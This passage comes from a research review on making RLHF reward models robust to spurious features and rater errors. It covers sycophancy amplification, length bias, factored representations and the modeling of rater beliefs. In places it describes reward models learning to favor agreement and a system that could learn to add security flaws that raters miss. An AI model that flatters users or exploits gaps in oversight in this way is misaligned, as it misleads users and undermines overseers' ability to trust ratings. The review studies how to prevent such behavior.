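Ng and colleagues also prove a result for developers who cannot name the spurious factors. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and show that if the raters are varied enough, developers can identify the factors they all share. These are the right factors if every rater cares about everything that matters and no spurious factor influences all of them. They acknowledge that a spurious factor that every rater takes into account would look just like a real one.

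Both conditions can fail. If a nurse values a warning about dosage and no other rater thinks of it, the method treats the warning as spurious, which is absorption. If every rater likes agreement, the method treats agreement as a shared value, which is reverse absorption. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn to favor agreement even from data that cover both sides of an issue, because raters tend to endorse whichever view the user expressed. The paper conjectures that models become more sycophantic when prompt writers also rate the answers. Comparing their ratings with those of independent raters could reveal the extra bias, but not any bias that both groups share.

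Ng and colleagues named the spurious feature in their experiments. They took questions in which the user suggests an answer and added "Yes, you are right." to some responses. The phrase usually came before a correct response in the training data, and they weakened that link in the test data. The method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for the method from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which penalises rewards that depend on a named feature.

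Their method also stayed within 5 percentage points of a reward model trained without the added phrase. A model that discarded information about correctness would have fallen further behind. But the phrase was designed to add nothing to quality, so the experiment does not show what happens with a feature like length, which is partly a sign of quality.

### Can a method find the spurious features itself?

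*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a method that does not require anyone to name a feature. It turns a language model's internal representation of an answer into two lists of numbers, and only the shorter list can affect the reward. A second network is trained to predict the raters' choices from the longer list, while the longer list is adjusted to make those predictions fail. Information that predicts the choices therefore tends to end up in the shorter list. The method also limits how much information the shorter list can hold, which tends to keep other information out.

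If raters like padding for its own sake, however, padding helps to predict their choices, and nothing in this procedure identifies it as a bias. Yang and colleagues prove that the right factors can be identified if the data come from environments that differ only in their spurious factors and the shorter list has the same distribution in every environment. The list must also contain everything needed to predict the reward, and the spurious factors must have no effect on the reward once the real ones are known. The last condition can hold if length merely accompanies good answers in the data, but not if raters are biased towards length itself. The training procedure also uses no information about which environment an answer came from.

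To test sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred solutions to maths problems by length and calculated the average reward in each group. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to remove length bias.

A flat result is a sensible target for correct maths solutions, but in general it would not reveal overcorrection. In the last column of the length table, long answers have an average reward of $0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0$, the same as the short, incomplete answer, so the result is flat even though most of the value of completeness has been lost. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the general point that removing a bias, shifting it to a related feature and overcorrecting can all look the same in an audit.

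Yang and colleagues also tested whether reward models still responded to one kind of quality, the correctness of the final answer. When they changed only the final answer in a correct solution to a wrong one, the reward fell in 86.1% of cases with their method, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. When they corrected a wrong answer instead, the reward rose in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. With an earlier method that filters information through a single compressed list, the reward fell in only 29.1% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong.

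This is good evidence that the new method still rewards correct final answers, but it does not show whether the method still rewards clear explanations. For open-ended dialogue, the researchers tested robustness to a stock opening phrase. On data similar to the training set, the new method's accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model. They did not run a matching test that changed only the completeness or tact of an answer.

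### What raters believe the system did

Some ratings are wrong because the rater is mistaken about the facts. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. A high rating would then count in favour of grasping the ball rather than holding a hand in front of it.

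They describe behaviour by a list of features. Let $R_i$ be the value the rater places on feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ the amount of it that is really present, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount the rater believes is present. Then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i.$$

The difference between the two is the bias term $b$. If the developer knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, ordinary linear algebra gives the remaining ambiguity exactly:

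$$\Lambda\big(\ker(\mathcal{E}) \cap \mathcal{V}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ turns feature values into ratings, and its kernel, $\ker(\mathcal{E})$, contains every change to those values that leaves all ratings the same. $\mathcal{V}$ contains the feature values that the developer considers possible, and $\Lambda$ turns feature values into the true values of behaviours. If the resulting set contains only zero, the ratings determine the true value of every behaviour.

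One of their examples concerns a person who rates computer code and misses a security flaw. Working code is worth 2 to the rater and a security flaw is worth −5, so the flawed code is worth −3, but the rater gives it a 2. If the rater never notices a flaw in any of the code, the ratings are equally consistent with a value of +5 for flaws, and a system could learn to add them. Now suppose the rater spots a flaw in another piece of working code and gives it −3. This rating shows that a flaw is worth −5, so the system can correct the earlier 2 to −3 even though the rater never found that flaw.

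The correction depends on knowing what the rater believed. The rater may have seen the first flaw and accepted it because the code was for a private experiment. If the model treats the flaw as overlooked, it replaces a considered judgement with −3 and absorbs a real preference. Lang and Forré also note that a trivial belief model can always fit the ratings. Its only feature is "goodness", and the rating shows how much goodness the rater believes is present. This model is useless because specifying how much goodness is really present requires already knowing the answer.

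For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest representing the true features by the internal state of a highly capable AI model. The rater's beliefs could come from the same model, instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version. The developer would learn the feature values from the ratings and the simulated beliefs, then apply them to the true features. Lang and Forré call the matching of beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. A useful experiment would include both flaws that raters miss and flaws they notice and accept, because only the accepted flaws could show whether the system overrules real preferences.
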